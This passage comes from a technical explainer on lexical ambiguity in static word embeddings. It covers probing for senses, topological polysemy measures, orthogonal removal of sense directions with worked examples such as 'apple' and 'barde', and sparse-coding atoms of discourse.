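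Even with equal weights, senses with longer vectors have more influence on the sum. According to *On the Curious Case of ℓ₂ norm of Sense Embeddings* (2022), the squared length of a sense vector is proportional to the logarithm of the sense's frequency. A sense that occurs 1,000 times would then have a vector √3 ≈ 1.7 times as long as that of a sense that occurs 10 times, so it would contribute 1.7 times as much to an equal-weight sum and about 170 times as much to a frequency-weighted one.

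Less dominant senses often have few occurrences. Even with equal-weight sums, recall declines somewhat for these senses, which Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues attribute to other factors, such as having too few examples to learn from. Microsoft Research's *Analyzing ambiguity and word embeddings by probing semantic classes*, a summary by the study's first author, reports recall above 80% for senses with more than 20 occurrences. Recall also depends on how many senses a word has. With ordinary vectors, it is between 0.6 and 0.7 for words with more than three classes.

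Rare senses may be easier to recover using both of word2vec's tables, the word vectors and the context vectors. Beekhuizen, Cui and Stevenson (2019), in *Representing lexical ambiguity in prototype models of lexical semantics*, tested this with CBOW, the version of word2vec that predicts a word from the average of the vectors around it. In their artificial language, "break" meant stopping a car in two thirds of its uses, reporting news in one sixth and smashing a plate in one sixth. They averaged the vectors for "woman" and "news" from one table and compared that average with the verb vectors in the other. The average was about as similar to "break" as to "report", even though "break" rarely meant reporting news. The method failed when they took all the vectors from one table.

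Another test used ordinary text with pseudowords, each made by merging two words, such as "pizza" and "water", into one token. The method chose the correct original word from context 85% of the time, compared with 73% for always choosing the more common one. But it compared the context with the original words' separate vectors, so the result provides little evidence about the pseudoword's own vector.

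### Telling ambiguous words from unambiguous ones

The second WIKI-PSE task is to predict whether a word has one class or several, without naming the classes. Half of the words are ambiguous, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The neural network reached 81.2% with ordinary word vectors, and logistic regression reached 77.9%. A classifier that used only each word's frequency reached 64.8%. Accuracy was highest for words with many senses, and it was close to 100% for those with six or more classes.

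The team suggests that the network may in effect detect individual classes and then count them. This would explain why it does much better with equal-weight sums (97.1%) than with frequency-weighted ones (81.1%). But the network might also reach 97.1% partly by detecting whether vectors were added at all, since the "sum" for a word with one class is a single trained vector, while an ambiguous word's is several vectors added together.

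The network may also have relied on the type of word. The words it most confidently classified as ambiguous included "liberty", "aurora", "smith" and "taylor". Of the ten it most confidently classified as unambiguous, eight were people's full names, such as "Patrick Rafter" and "Judd Winick". Full names rarely have a second class, so a network could do well by identifying them, without detecting any mixture of senses. The frequency baseline does not rule this out. A fairer test would compare ambiguous and unambiguous words of the same type, such as single-word common nouns.

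Results were weaker on a second dataset, which used 26 broad noun categories and embeddings published by other researchers. The best accuracy was 73.0%, 5.7 percentage points above the 67.3% from frequency alone. On WIKI-PSE, the advantage over frequency was 16.4 points. Static vectors seem to contain some information about ambiguity beyond what frequency provides, but how much depends heavily on the words and labels.

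### Coarse classes and missing verbs

The 34 classes are much broader than dictionary senses. Paris in France and Paris in Texas are both locations, so WIKI-PSE treats them as the same sense. A high score therefore shows that probes can recover broad categories, but gives little evidence about whether they can recover distinctions within a category. WIKI-PSE also counts some words as ambiguous because of obscure names, such as "Friday", which is both a time and a location because of a place called Friday Mountain.

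The labels also depend on which mentions Wikipedia's editors chose to link. An editor probably has more reason to link the name of a company than an apple in a list of ingredients. The fruit's share of linked mentions may therefore differ a lot from its share of all uses, so the 30% threshold is specific to this corpus and these labels.

WIKI-PSE contains only nouns, including names, so good results on it may not carry over to verbs like "run" or "serve". When Xue and colleagues gave the noun, verb and adjective uses of each word separate vectors, scores on the noun pairs of SimLex-999, a test of word similarity, changed by at most 0.007. Scores on its adjective pairs rose in every setting, by up to 0.059. Mixing parts of speech therefore seems to do less damage to nouns than to other words.

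### Detecting ambiguity from a word's neighbourhood

Some methods look for signs of ambiguity without sense labels, usually in how a word's neighbours are arranged. On average, ambiguous words are farther from their nearest neighbours than words with one sense. *Probing Lexical Ambiguity* (Beekhuizen, Armstrong and Stevenson, 2021) confirmed this for word2vec with 5,395 English words, after controlling for frequency, length and several other properties. Results with GloVe were less consistent, and its vectors were more sensitive to word frequency.

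A word with a single broad meaning can also have a spread-out neighbourhood, so it can look ambiguous on this measure. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* includes an experiment that merged pairs of similar words, such as "mango" and "papaya", into one token with a broader meaning. In a corpus of recipes, the average neighbour distance was 0.29 for these merged tokens and 0.28 for natural homonyms.

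Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020), in *Topology of Word Embeddings*, proposed looking at the shape of the neighbourhood around a word's vector. They imagine a manifold, a space that looks flat close up, in which every meaning has its own point. The word "mole" can mean a birthmark or a spy, so giving it one vector pinches the space by gluing two distant points together. Removing an ordinary point from a surface leaves its immediate surroundings in one piece, but removing the glued point for "mole" leaves separate pieces, one for each meaning.

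A real embedding has only scattered points, so the team estimates how separate the pieces are with a technique called persistent homology. Their measure, topological polysemy, has five steps:

1. Scale all word vectors to length 1.
2. Take the n nearest neighbours of the word, leaving out the word itself.
3. Subtract the word's vector from each neighbour and scale the result to length 1, which leaves only the direction from the word to that neighbour.
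4. Grow a ball around each of these points and record the radius at which each group merges with another.
5. Combine the radii into one number. The team's formula makes this proportional to their sum.

The sum is larger when wide gaps separate the groups. Suppose a word's four neighbours lie at angles of 0°, 10°, 20° and 30° around it. The three gaps that the balls must bridge are 0.17 each, or 0.52 in total. If the neighbours instead form two groups, at 0° and 10° and at 180° and 190°, the gaps are 0.17, 0.17 and 1.99, or 2.34 in total. But four neighbours spread evenly at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° have a total of 4.24, although they form no groups. The measure responds to general spread as well as to separate clusters, so a high value need not mean that a word has several senses. Jakubowski and colleagues call the final step "rather crude".

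They tested the measure on fastText vectors, another kind of static embedding, trained on 65 million words. For 100 words with sense counts from human annotators, the measure had a correlation of 0.424 with the number of senses when it used 50 neighbours, which means it accounted for about 18% of the variation. The correlation was about zero with 10 neighbours and 0.333 with 100. For 62,049 words with WordNet sense counts, the correlation at 50 neighbours was 0.085, or less than 1% of the variation. The team points out that WordNet's senses are very fine-grained and that their corpus was too small to give good vectors for most words.

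The measure had almost no correlation with word frequency (−0.006). The team takes this as a sign that the measure detects ambiguity itself, and the result does rule out frequency as the explanation for the 0.424. However, frequent words tend to have more senses, so a measure that closely tracked the number of senses should also correlate somewhat with frequency. The values for individual words are also hard to interpret. "Sniff" has three senses and scored 27.3, "bow" has five and scored 28.5, and "house" has 14 and scored 29.0.

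In *Topological Data Analysis for Word Sense Disambiguation*, Rawson, Dooley and colleagues (2022) used persistent homology to predict how many senses a word has from word2vec vectors. Their best average relative error was 0.518 for words with 2 to 19 senses, equivalent to being off by about two for a word with four senses. The error fell to 0.19 for words with 10 to 19 senses, but guessing 13 every time would give about 0.18 if the words were spread evenly over that range. The best neighbourhood size was 25 for words with few senses and 200 for words with many, so choosing it well requires knowing roughly how many senses the word has.

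A similar method applied to language models also found irregularities with causes other than multiple senses. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether the region around each token in four models' embedding tables could belong to a smooth manifold with limited curvature. In GPT-2, 68 of 50,257 tokens failed the test. Across the four models, a few of the irregular tokens were words with several uses, such as "affect" and "monitor", but most were fragments of words or tokens that can only begin a word.

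## Separating a known sense by moving the vector along one direction

A probe reads a vector without changing it, but we can also look for the fruit sense of "apple" by removing the company sense from the vector and checking the nearest neighbours of the result. If they change from computer makers to fruit, the original vector probably already held the fruit sense. This only works if we can name the sense to remove in advance and find a direction (a unit vector) that represents it.

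### Adding, subtracting and removing

Moving a word vector v along a direction d by a step t gives

v′ = v + t d

A positive t adds more of whatever d represents and a negative t subtracts it. Since d has length 1, the dot product of the vector with d changes by exactly t. Orthogonal removal picks the step that brings this dot product to zero:

v′ = v − (v · d) d

A fixed step subtracts the same amount from every word's vector, whether or not the word had any of the property, while orthogonal removal subtracts only the vector's component along the chosen direction. In *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019), Dev and Phillips describe both as ways to reduce gender bias in a whole table of vectors, and consider orthogonal removal the better baseline. They expect it to do little harm because a 300-dimensional space still has 299 dimensions afterwards.

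We can also vary t and list the nearest neighbours at each value. The table does this for the earlier toy vector, apple = (0.72, 0.56), which is 0.3 times fruit = (1, 0) plus 0.7 times company = (0.6, 0.8). The direction is the company vector.

| Amount of company subtracted | Resulting vector | Cosine with fruit | Cosine with company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.72, 0.56) | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 0.40 | (0.48, 0.24) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
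| 0.70 | (0.30, 0) | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.88 (orthogonal removal) | (0.192, −0.144) | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1.50 | (−0.18, −0.64) | −0.27 | −0.93 |

The sweep reaches the fruit sense exactly at 0.70, the weight of the company sense in the sum. Orthogonal removal goes past this point. Because the two senses have a cosine of 0.6, forcing the cosine with company to 0 also removes the part of the fruit sense that overlaps with the company sense. The cosine with fruit therefore ends at 0.80, barely above its starting value of 0.79.

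Stopping at 0.70 would be better, but it requires knowing the company sense's weight and the length of its sense vector. The main advantage of orthogonal removal is that it needs neither. Fixing the step on other words first is safer than stopping the sweep wherever the neighbours look most like fruit, because that would mean choosing the result one hoped for.

Only the vector for "apple" should change. Removing the company direction from every vector in the table can bring company names back into the list of neighbours, because it makes their vectors much shorter and the cosine divides by length. For a word that had a cosine of 0.9 with the direction, the shortening multiplies its cosine with the edited "apple" by 1 / √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.3.

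### How much of the kept sense survives

The toy case follows a general rule. Let f be the vector of the sense to keep and c the vector of the sense to remove, both of length 1, with a cosine of r between them. If the word's vector is v = a f + b c, then

v · c = a r + b

v − (a r + b) c = a (f − r c)

The squared length of f − r c is 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r². The remainder therefore has length a √(1 − r²), and its cosine with f is √(1 − r²). For "apple", a is 0.3 and r is 0.6, so the remainder has length 0.24 and its cosine with f is 0.80.

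The final cosine doesn't depend on b, the weight of the unwanted company sense, because removing that sense's exact vector eliminates it however dominant it is. The cosine doesn't depend on a either, so without noise the fruit sense would reach 0.80 at a share of 5%, as it does at 30%.

This makes removal a better test than you might think from the small rise from 0.79 to 0.80. Before removal, a word that only meant the company would still have a cosine of 0.60 with fruit. Afterwards, its vector would be zero, while the vector for "apple" would still point roughly at fruit.

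Removing a minor sense can also make a vector worse, because √(1 − r²) is the best possible outcome. Taking fruit out of "apple" leaves (0, 0.56) and lowers the vector's cosine with company from 0.96 to 0.80.

Real vectors also contain noise, meaning anything that the weighted sum of senses does not account for. Most of it survives the removal, while the signal shrinks to a √(1 − r²). If the noise has length s and is orthogonal to both senses, which is roughly true of random noise in hundreds of dimensions, the cosine with the kept sense becomes

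a (1 − r²) / √(a² (1 − r²) + s²)

The table uses an invented noise length of 0.2.

| Weight of kept sense (a) | Cosine between senses (r) | Length of remainder before noise | Cosine with kept sense, no noise | Cosine with kept sense, noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
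| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

A sense becomes hard to distinguish from noise if it is rare or closely related to the one removed. The fruit sense of a word used mostly for a company is likely to be lost because it is rare, while the tree and fruit senses of "plum" are likely to be hard to separate because they are closely related.

A noise length of 0.2 may be too low. In the pseudoword tests by Arora and colleagues, the learned vectors differed from the predicted sums by at least half their own length, which for "apple" would be about 0.49. With that much noise, the 0.80 falls to 0.35. However, part of the gap in those tests was a difference in length, which does no harm here.

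Cosine similarity ignores length, so it doesn't show when removing a direction has left very little of the vector. A remainder of length 0.04 still produces a list of nearest neighbours that looks as definite as any other, even if most of the list is due to noise. Anyone who removes a direction should therefore report how much of the vector was left.

### Choosing the direction

So far the direction has been the exact vector of the unwanted sense, which nobody has in practice. The simplest substitute is the vector of one seed word, scaled to length 1. For the company sense of "apple", the seed word could be "microsoft".

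A single seed has to be very close to the unwanted sense. If its cosine with that sense is ρ, removing the seed's direction leaves a piece of the sense with length b √(1 − ρ²). For "apple", b is 0.7, so a seed with a cosine of 0.8 leaves a piece of length 0.42, which is more than the fruit sense's contribution of 0.3. The cosine has to exceed about 0.90 before the leftover piece of the company sense is shorter than the fruit sense's contribution. The dominance of the unwanted sense therefore matters when using a seed, although it makes no difference when using the exact sense vector.

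Seed words can also be ambiguous. Dev and Phillips point out that "man" has many more senses than "woman", since it can refer to humankind or to a person in general, and occurs in expressions like "oh man". They prefer pairs with fewer senses, such as "he" and "she". "Blackberry" is one of the nearest neighbours of "apple" in the vectors of Neelakantan and colleagues, but it would be a bad seed because removing its direction would remove the fruit sense along with the phone sense.

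Using many words instead of one averages out some of the peculiarities of individual words. The usual method takes pairs of words that differ in the chosen property, subtracts the second word's vector from the first's in each pair, and averages the differences. The subtraction cancels what the two words share. The result is the same as averaging the vectors on each side and subtracting one average from the other.

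Word pairs can also define more than one direction. The interactive article *Steering Word Embeddings* takes the difference vectors of ten gendered word pairs, finds the ten directions along which they vary most, and removes those directions from 100-dimensional GloVe vectors. Removing more directions leaves less of the property behind but eventually discards unrelated information.

Orthogonally removing a difference between two word vectors has a different effect from removing a single seed word. Removing company minus fruit from "apple" leaves (0.80, 0.40), which has the same cosine, 0.89, with both senses. That is the goal when reducing bias, but isolating the fruit sense requires moving the vector past this neutral point.

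Another option is to remove from the unwanted sense's direction any component along the sense to keep, and then remove what remains from the word's vector. *Schrödinger's Bat* (2022), which studies image generators that draw both meanings of an ambiguous word, does something similar with text prompt encodings. It constructs a direction for one sense, makes it orthogonal to encodings of the other sense, and uses it to edit an ambiguous prompt towards the intended meaning. In the toy example, the part of company orthogonal to fruit is (0, 1), and removing it from "apple" leaves (0.72, 0), which points exactly along fruit.

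Moving a vector along one direction works well for editing it but is a poor test of which senses it contained. If "apple" had only ever meant the company, its vector would be (0.6, 0.8), and the same removal would leave (0.6, 0), which also points exactly in the fruit direction. The method keeps everything that resembles the fruit sense, including the overlap that comes from the company sense, so it would appear to find a fruit sense in a word that never had one.

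The table compares what each of these directions does to "apple". The ambiguous seed is an equal mixture of the two senses.

| Direction removed | What is left | Cosine with fruit | Cosine with company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | (0.192, −0.144) | 0.80 | 0 |
| Company minus fruit | (0.80, 0.40) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Part of company orthogonal to fruit | (0.72, 0) | 1 | 0.60 |
| Ambiguous seed | (−0.08, 0.16) | −0.45 | 0.45 |

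With the ambiguous seed, an attempt to remove the company leaves a vector that points away from fruit.

A trained classifier also gives a direction. For logistic regression, this is the weight vector scaled to length 1, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Moving a word's vector along it is the shortest way to change the classifier's prediction. But a large enough step will change the prediction for any word, so the change alone isn't evidence about the word's senses. The weights also reflect whatever separated the training examples, so if the company names were rarer than the fruit names, part of the direction will represent word frequency.

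Removing one classifier's direction often leaves enough information for a new classifier to detect the same property. *Steering Word Embeddings* describes a method by Ravfogel and colleagues that trains a classifier, removes its direction, and repeats both steps on what remains. This removes the property more thoroughly than a single step. Each round also shortens the vector, and the part that represents a rare sense may already be small.

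The remaining option is to fit the direction to human ratings. In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, Erk and Apidianaki (2024) compared directions for properties such as the danger of animals and the cost of clothes. They built some from seed words, with "safe", "harmless" and "calm" at one end of the danger scale and "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening" at the other. They fitted others to people's ratings of individual words, so that a word's position along the direction would match its rating. They then checked how often each direction correctly ordered pairs of words in which at least one word had been held out from the fitting.

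With GloVe vectors, the seed words alone put 64% of pairs in the right order, and the ratings alone put 54%. Ordering the words by frequency, which does not use meaning, did better than the ratings alone, at 58%. Combining the ratings with the seed words raised accuracy to 80%, with the largest gain where the seed words alone had failed. Accuracy rose from 46% to 78% for the speed of sports but stayed at 87% for the gender of first names.

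The ratings alone failed because there were too few of them. Most categories had about 50 rated words, and a direction in this space has 300 numbers to adjust, so some direction will fit almost any set of ratings. Erk and Apidianaki confirmed this by shuffling the ratings among the words and found that the fit was still perfect every time. A direction that perfectly separates 20 fruits from 20 companies is equally poor evidence until someone tests it on words that weren't used to choose it.

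These experiments tested graded properties, not word senses, but ambiguity still caused problems. The seed-based direction greatly overestimated the size of "mammoth", perhaps because the word is also an adjective meaning huge. People also rated the words without context, so a rating may reflect a different sense from the one that dominates the vector.

### "Suit" without "lawsuit"

Orthogonal removal was first useful in search. Widdows (2003), in *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval*, gives the example of someone interested in spiders who searches for "web NOT internet". An ordinary Boolean search excludes only the documents about "web" that contain the string "internet", so it still returns a page about browsers and modems that doesn't use the word.

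Widdows instead changes the query, making the vector for "web" orthogonal to the vector for "internet" and looking for documents close to the result. Words related to "internet" have vectors that point in similar directions, so the query moves away from them too. This reduced the occurrence of synonyms and neighbours of the unwanted word by as much as 76% compared with Boolean search.

Widdows and colleagues later used their "suit" example to explain why this works. Making the vector for "suit" orthogonal to the vector for "lawsuit" should leave mostly the garment sense, so someone looking for clothes doesn't have to list every legal term to exclude.

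The 76% figure is the largest reduction, not a typical one. It also measures only whether unwanted words disappear, which would happen even if the query vector had lost both its senses. Geometry almost guarantees that they disappear, because a word with a cosine of 0.9 to "lawsuit" can have a cosine of at most √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.44 with any vector orthogonal to "lawsuit".

In later work summarised by Widdows and colleagues, Basile, Caputo and Semeraro measured whether the wanted documents move up in search results. They averaged the vectors of five relevant documents, made the average orthogonal to the vector of one irrelevant document, and used the new vector to reorder the results. Mean average precision, a score that rewards placing relevant documents near the top, rose by up to 10.8% relative to the baseline. With 40 relevant and 40 irrelevant documents, it rose by 66%. Most of this larger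 gain may come from having 40 relevant documents to average, which would improve the search even without removing the irrelevant direction.

### "Barde" without the bacon

The French word "barde" is a good test case because its main senses are unrelated. "Le barde" is a poet, and "la barde" is a slice of bacon that a cook wraps around a roast. In *Random vector generation of a semantic space*, Delpech and Ploux (2017) built vectors for 54,685 French terms from a synonym dictionary. After the word itself, the neighbour list for "barde" starts with "aède" (a singer-poet of ancient Greece), followed by "tranche de lard" (slice of bacon), which has a cosine of 0.717 with "barde".

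After the direction of "tranche de lard" was removed from the vector for "barde", that term disappeared from the list and poets and singers filled the top. The edited vector has a cosine of 0.697 with the original. This matches the formula: removing a direction that has cosine p with the original vector leaves a vector that has cosine √(1 − p²) with it, and √(1 − 0.717²) = 0.697.

The other neighbours follow a rule of their own. If a word had a cosine of x with "barde" and has a cosine of q with the bacon term, its cosine with the edited vector is

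(x − 0.717 q) / 0.697

Delpech and Ploux list the cosines before and after the removal, so we can use the rule in reverse to calculate q, shown in the last column of this table.

| Neighbour | Meaning | Before | After | Implied cosine with "tranche de lard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aède | singer-poet | 0.839 | 0.744 | 0.45 |
| poète | poet | 0.533 | 0.629 | 0.13 |
| lamelle | thin strip | 0.315 | 0.215 | 0.23 |
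| panne | pork fat, among other things | 0.216 | 0.224 | 0.08 |
| harnais | harness | 0.148 | 0.161 | 0.05 |

The interference from the bacon term itself is "totally eliminated", as Delpech and Ploux write, but "lamelle" and "panne", which seem to belong to the same kitchen sense, are still among the 100 nearest neighbours. "Panne" moved slightly closer. Its cosine with "tranche de lard" is only 0.08, so removing that direction could hardly affect it, and dividing by 0.697 raises every cosine by 43%. Removing the direction of one seed term removes only the part of the sense that lies along that direction.

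"Harnais" probably remains for a different reason. "Barde" can also mean armour for a horse, and moving the vector did not remove that sense. Removing one of the word's three senses leaves a mixture of the other two, in which the armour sense is more prominent than before.

The fall for "aède" shows that the move also damaged the sense it was supposed to keep. The implied cosine between "aède", a Greek poet, and bacon is 0.45, although the two should be unrelated. The likely cause is that "barde" is a synonym of both and pulls their vectors together, just as "right" does with "left" and "wrong". The seed therefore contained some of the poet sense, which it was meant to leave unchanged.

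Delpech and Ploux say that noise is the only limit on how many terms can be subtracted. Subtracting "harnais" as well would remove the horse armour sense. But if two directions are not orthogonal, removing the second puts back some of the first. Making the directions orthogonal to each other first prevents this, though removing each one may still take away part of the poet sense.

These vectors are also unusually well suited to the method. The program gives each term a random vector, adds up the vectors in each group of synonyms, and then adds up the groups that contain a given term. The vector for "barde" is therefore exactly the sum of its synonym groups. In word2vec or GloVe, a word's vector is only approximately a sum of its senses, and the error is sizeable. The "barde" example shows that removal works when a word's vector is a sum and a close synonym is available as the seed, but it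 doesn't show that learned vectors meet these conditions.

*Semantic Technology-Assisted Review (STAR)* (2017) applies the same method to vectors built from the text of US patents. In these patents, "mantle" can mean a heating mantle used in laboratories or form part of the lymphoma term "mantle cell". The word's original neighbours mix the two senses. Removing "burkitt", the name of a lymphoma, leaves "stirrer", "flask" and "round-bottom" near the top of the list. Removing "stirrer" instead leaves "centrocytic", "burkitt" and "mantle-cell". Recovering each sense by removing the other is better evidence than a single removal, because noise is unlikely to produce two sensible lists.

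However, the cosines printed with those lists do not match the formula. "Mantle" has a cosine of 0.547 with "burkitt", so the edited vector should have a cosine of 0.84 with the original, but the printed value is 0.476. The calculation behind the lists must have differed somewhat from the one described.

### Off-target effects and oversized steps

Moving a vector along one direction usually changes its position along others. If e is another unit vector, representing some property that should stay the same, then

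e · (v + t d) − e · v = t (d · e)

Moving the vector by t along one direction changes its reading on another direction e by exactly t times the cosine between the two directions. In the toy example, removing the company sense from "apple" is a step of −0.88, and the cosine between company and fruit is 0.6. The reading on fruit therefore changes by −0.88 × 0.6 = −0.528, from 0.72 to 0.192.

In an example from *Steering Word Embeddings*, completing "man is to woman as doctor is to" with the nearest vector gave "nurse" before the gender direction was removed and "physician" afterward. But the removal also discards the difference between "actor" and "actress", which is part of what those words mean.

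Two random directions in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.06, so moving a vector by 1 along one changes its projection onto the other by only about 0.06. Directions learned from words are often much closer together. For example, companies and fruit differ in how concrete they are, how often people write about them and what kind of text they appear in, and a direction that separates them is likely to reflect all of these differences.

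The identity suggests a way to protect a property that someone can name in advance. They can subtract from d its component along e, scale the result back to length 1 and move the vector along that direction instead, which leaves the reading on e unchanged. Properties that nobody named can still change. As with the fruit sense earlier, a result protected this way can't count as evidence.

As the step size t grows, v + t d points more and more in the direction of d, and the original word has less influence on the result. For example, if two unrelated words have vectors of length 1, orthogonal to each other and to d, moving both 3 units along d raises the cosine between them from 0 to 9 / 10 = 0.9. Their nearest neighbours will then be much the same, and most of them will be neighbours of d.

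A sweep can therefore seem to reveal a food sense in "apple" when the same sweep would also seem to reveal one in "carpet". Applying the same step to a few unrelated words is a quick way to check for this, and a step of the same size in a random direction is another useful comparison. Orthogonal removal is less prone to the problem because its step is never longer than the vector itself.

### Does "not X" mean orthogonal to X?

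Widdows called his method negation, but linguists have objected that negation in ordinary language rarely works this way. In *"Not not bad" is not "bad"* (2013), Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom argue that something described as "not blue" is still a colour. The vector for "not blue" should therefore stay close to those of other colours and differ from "blue" only in the features that distinguish one colour from another. Making it orthogonal to "blue" would also remove the information that it is a colour.

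Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues (2017), in *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives*, studied what people expect after a negation. For example, "This is not a dog, it is a wolf" sounds natural, while "This is not a dog, it is a screwdriver" does not. They asked people to rate the plausibility of such sentences from 1 to 5 for about 2,600 pairs of nouns, and kept the pairs on which the raters were consistent. The median rating was 4.1 when the second noun was among the nearest neighbours of the first in a vector space, and 1.2 when the nouns were unrelated. "Not a dog" therefore suggests something whose vector is close to that of "dog".

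Treating negation as orthogonality also makes a word and its negation different kinds of mathematical object, as Lewis (2020) points out in *Towards Logical Negation in Compositional Distributional Semantics*. "Dog" is a single vector, but its negation is the whole space of vectors orthogonal to it, which has only one dimension fewer than the original space. Lewis avoids this problem by representing both as matrices.

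Most of these objections don't apply to separating senses. Someone who wants "apple" but not the company wants to remove part of a vector that already contains the answer, not to find what might replace a company in conversation. Kruszewski and colleagues themselves accept that orthogonality makes sense for searches like "web NOT internet".

Their counterexample still applies to related senses, however. They note that someone who is "Italian but not Roman" has much in common with Romans, such as speaking Italian, and orthogonal removal would delete all of it. In the earlier notation, this pair of senses has a high r. "Bank" the institution and "bank" the building share money, staff and opening hours, so making one orthogonal to the other removes much of what both mean.

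## Finding the senses when none is named in advance

Removing the company sense from "apple" requires knowing that "apple" has one. The vector alone isn't enough to identify the senses, because infinitely many combinations of other vectors add up to it. The two main methods for finding them therefore also use the vectors of other words. Sparse coding looks for a limited set of shared vectors that can be combined to make the vector of every word in the table. Neighbour clustering sorts the words closest to "apple" into groups.

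### Why other words help

A toy example in three dimensions shows how ambiguous words can reveal each other's senses. Suppose fruit is (1, 0, 0), company is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and colour is (0, 0, 1). "Apple" is 0.3 fruit and 0.7 company, which gives (0.72, 0.56, 0), and "blackberry" is half fruit and half company, which gives (0.80, 0.40, 0). These two words define a plane that contains both senses, but many other pairs of vectors in that plane could be combined to give the same two word vectors.

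"Orange" and "peach" mix fruit with colour instead. Their vectors, (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0.8, 0, 0.2), define a different plane, which meets the plane of "apple" and "blackberry" in a line along (1, 0, 0), the fruit sense. We can therefore find the fruit sense from four ambiguous words, even though none of them has only that sense. To find the company sense in the same way, we would need words that mix it with a sense other than fruit, as "amazon" mixes it with a river.

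Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a general uniqueness result for the vectors that language models compute from whole texts. They assume that every vector is exactly a sum of at most K vectors from a fixed stock, with no negative weights, and that the vectors in the stock are sufficiently distinct. If every possible set of K vectors from the stock occurs in enough different proportions, no other stock of the same size can produce all the texts' vectors from at most K vectors each. A smaller stock would need at least 2K vectors for some texts.

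A table of word vectors can't meet that condition. With a stock of 2,000 vectors and K = 5, there are about 265 trillion possible sets, but a table has perhaps 100,000 words. Word vectors are also only approximately sums of their senses. The theorem helps explain why sharing narrows the possibilities, but it doesn't guarantee that sparse coding will find the right senses.

### Atoms of discourse

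In the text model of Arora and colleagues, a clothing topic favours the clothing sense of "tie", so the topic's vector should be close to the vector of that sense and can stand in for it. They call these shared topic vectors atoms of discourse, and write each word as

v_w = α_w,1 A₁ + α_w,2 A₂ + … + α_w,m A_m + η_w

Here A₁ to A_m are the atoms, all of length 1, and η_w is whatever they fail to explain. At most k of the weights α may differ from zero. The aim is to choose the atoms and weights that minimise the total squared error over all words:

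Σ_w | v_w − Σ_j α_w,j A_j |²

The team used 300-dimensional vectors trained on 3 billion words of Wikipedia and described each word's vector using at most five of about 2,000 atoms. There are far fewer atoms than words, so many words must share a typical atom.

Finding the best atoms and weights together is very hard, so the team used a standard algorithm called k-SVD, which alternates between them:

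1. Start with a rough set of atoms, for example random ones.
2. Keep the atoms fixed and find up to five atoms, with weights, that best reproduce each word's vector.
3. Keep each word's choice of atoms fixed and adjust the atoms one at a time, along with their weights, to reduce the error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

A common way to do step 2 resembles orthogonal removal. Suppose the atoms include the fruit and company vectors from the two-dimensional example. "Apple", at (0.72, 0.56), has a dot product of 0.88 with company and 0.72 with fruit, so the program picks company first. Removing that direction leaves (0.192, −0.144), and the program then picks the atom closest to this remainder, which is fruit. It refits both weights together and gets exactly 0.3 for fruit and 0.7 for company. The refitting is needed because orthogonal removal subtracts too much when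 two senses overlap.

If k were 1, each word would belong to a single atom and the method would be a form of ordinary clustering. Allowing five atoms per word makes the clusters overlap, so "tie" can share one cluster with trousers and another with football results.

The weights also provide some support for the claim that a word's vector is a weighted sum of its senses. The objective allows negative weights, but most came out positive. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the topics a word appears in explain its occurrences better than the topics it doesn't appear in.

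### Why five atoms per word and 2,000 in total

The maximum is five for every word, however many senses it has. The team also tried varying the limit, for example by word frequency, but this worked no better.

Raising the limit on atoms per word adds noise because the weights must get smaller as their number grows. The atoms chosen for a word are usually quite different from each other, so the squares of their weights add up to at most roughly the squared length of the word's vector. For a vector of length 1, the smallest of five weights can be no more than about 1/√5 = 0.45, and the smallest of 20 no more than about 0.22. A random vector of length 1 in 300 dimensions would have a dot product of about 0.2 with the closest of 2,000 random atoms, so most of the later atoms would be hard to tell from chance matches.

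To choose the total number, the team ran the algorithm several times from different random starts. Many atoms from one run had a very close match in another, so combining the runs and merging duplicates left a set about the same size as one run's. These matches are also evidence that the atoms reflect something in the vectors and not just the starting point. The team discarded about 100 atoms that seemed to have no meaning because they were used by very many words or had no words close to them.

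Adding more atoms produces finer senses only up to a point. Khodak, Risteski and colleagues (2017) report in *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* that atoms become repetitive beyond a few thousand. Researchers who use atoms to summarise the topics of a collection of texts choose far fewer. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, puts the practical limit at 100 or 200 topics, beyond which they lose coherence.

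### The atoms of "tie" and "spring"

People can interpret an atom by looking at the words closest to it. One atom's neighbours include "instagram", "twitter" and "tumblr", and another's include "membrane", "mitochondria" and "cytoplasm". The table shows the five atoms that Arora and colleagues found for "tie" and for "spring", with topic labels added.

| Word | Words near the atom | Topic |
|---|---|---|
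| tie | trousers, blouse, waistcoat, skirt | clothing |
| tie | season, teams, winning, league | sports competitions |
| tie | scoreline, goalless, equaliser, replay | football results |
| tie | wires, cables, wiring, electrical | wiring |
| tie | operatic, soprano, mezzo, baritone | opera singers |
| spring | beginning, until, months, year | dates |
| spring | dampers, brakes, suspension, wheels | vehicle parts |
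| spring | flower, flowering, fragrant, lilies | flowers |
| spring | creek, brook, river, fork | streams |
| spring | humid, winters, summers, warm | climate |

The clothing and football atoms match two of the senses of "tie" that the team started with. The opera atom is clearly wrong. The team notes that the last atom or two are often mistakes, which we would expect if the last atoms chosen mostly fit noise.

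Other atoms are reasonable topics but don't correspond to separate senses. Dates, flowers and climate all relate to spring the season, and two of the atoms for "tie" are about sport. Neither word has a clear atom for its verb sense, to fasten for "tie" and to leap for "spring", although wiring is the closest match to fastening. Counting a word's atoms would therefore be a poor way to count its senses.

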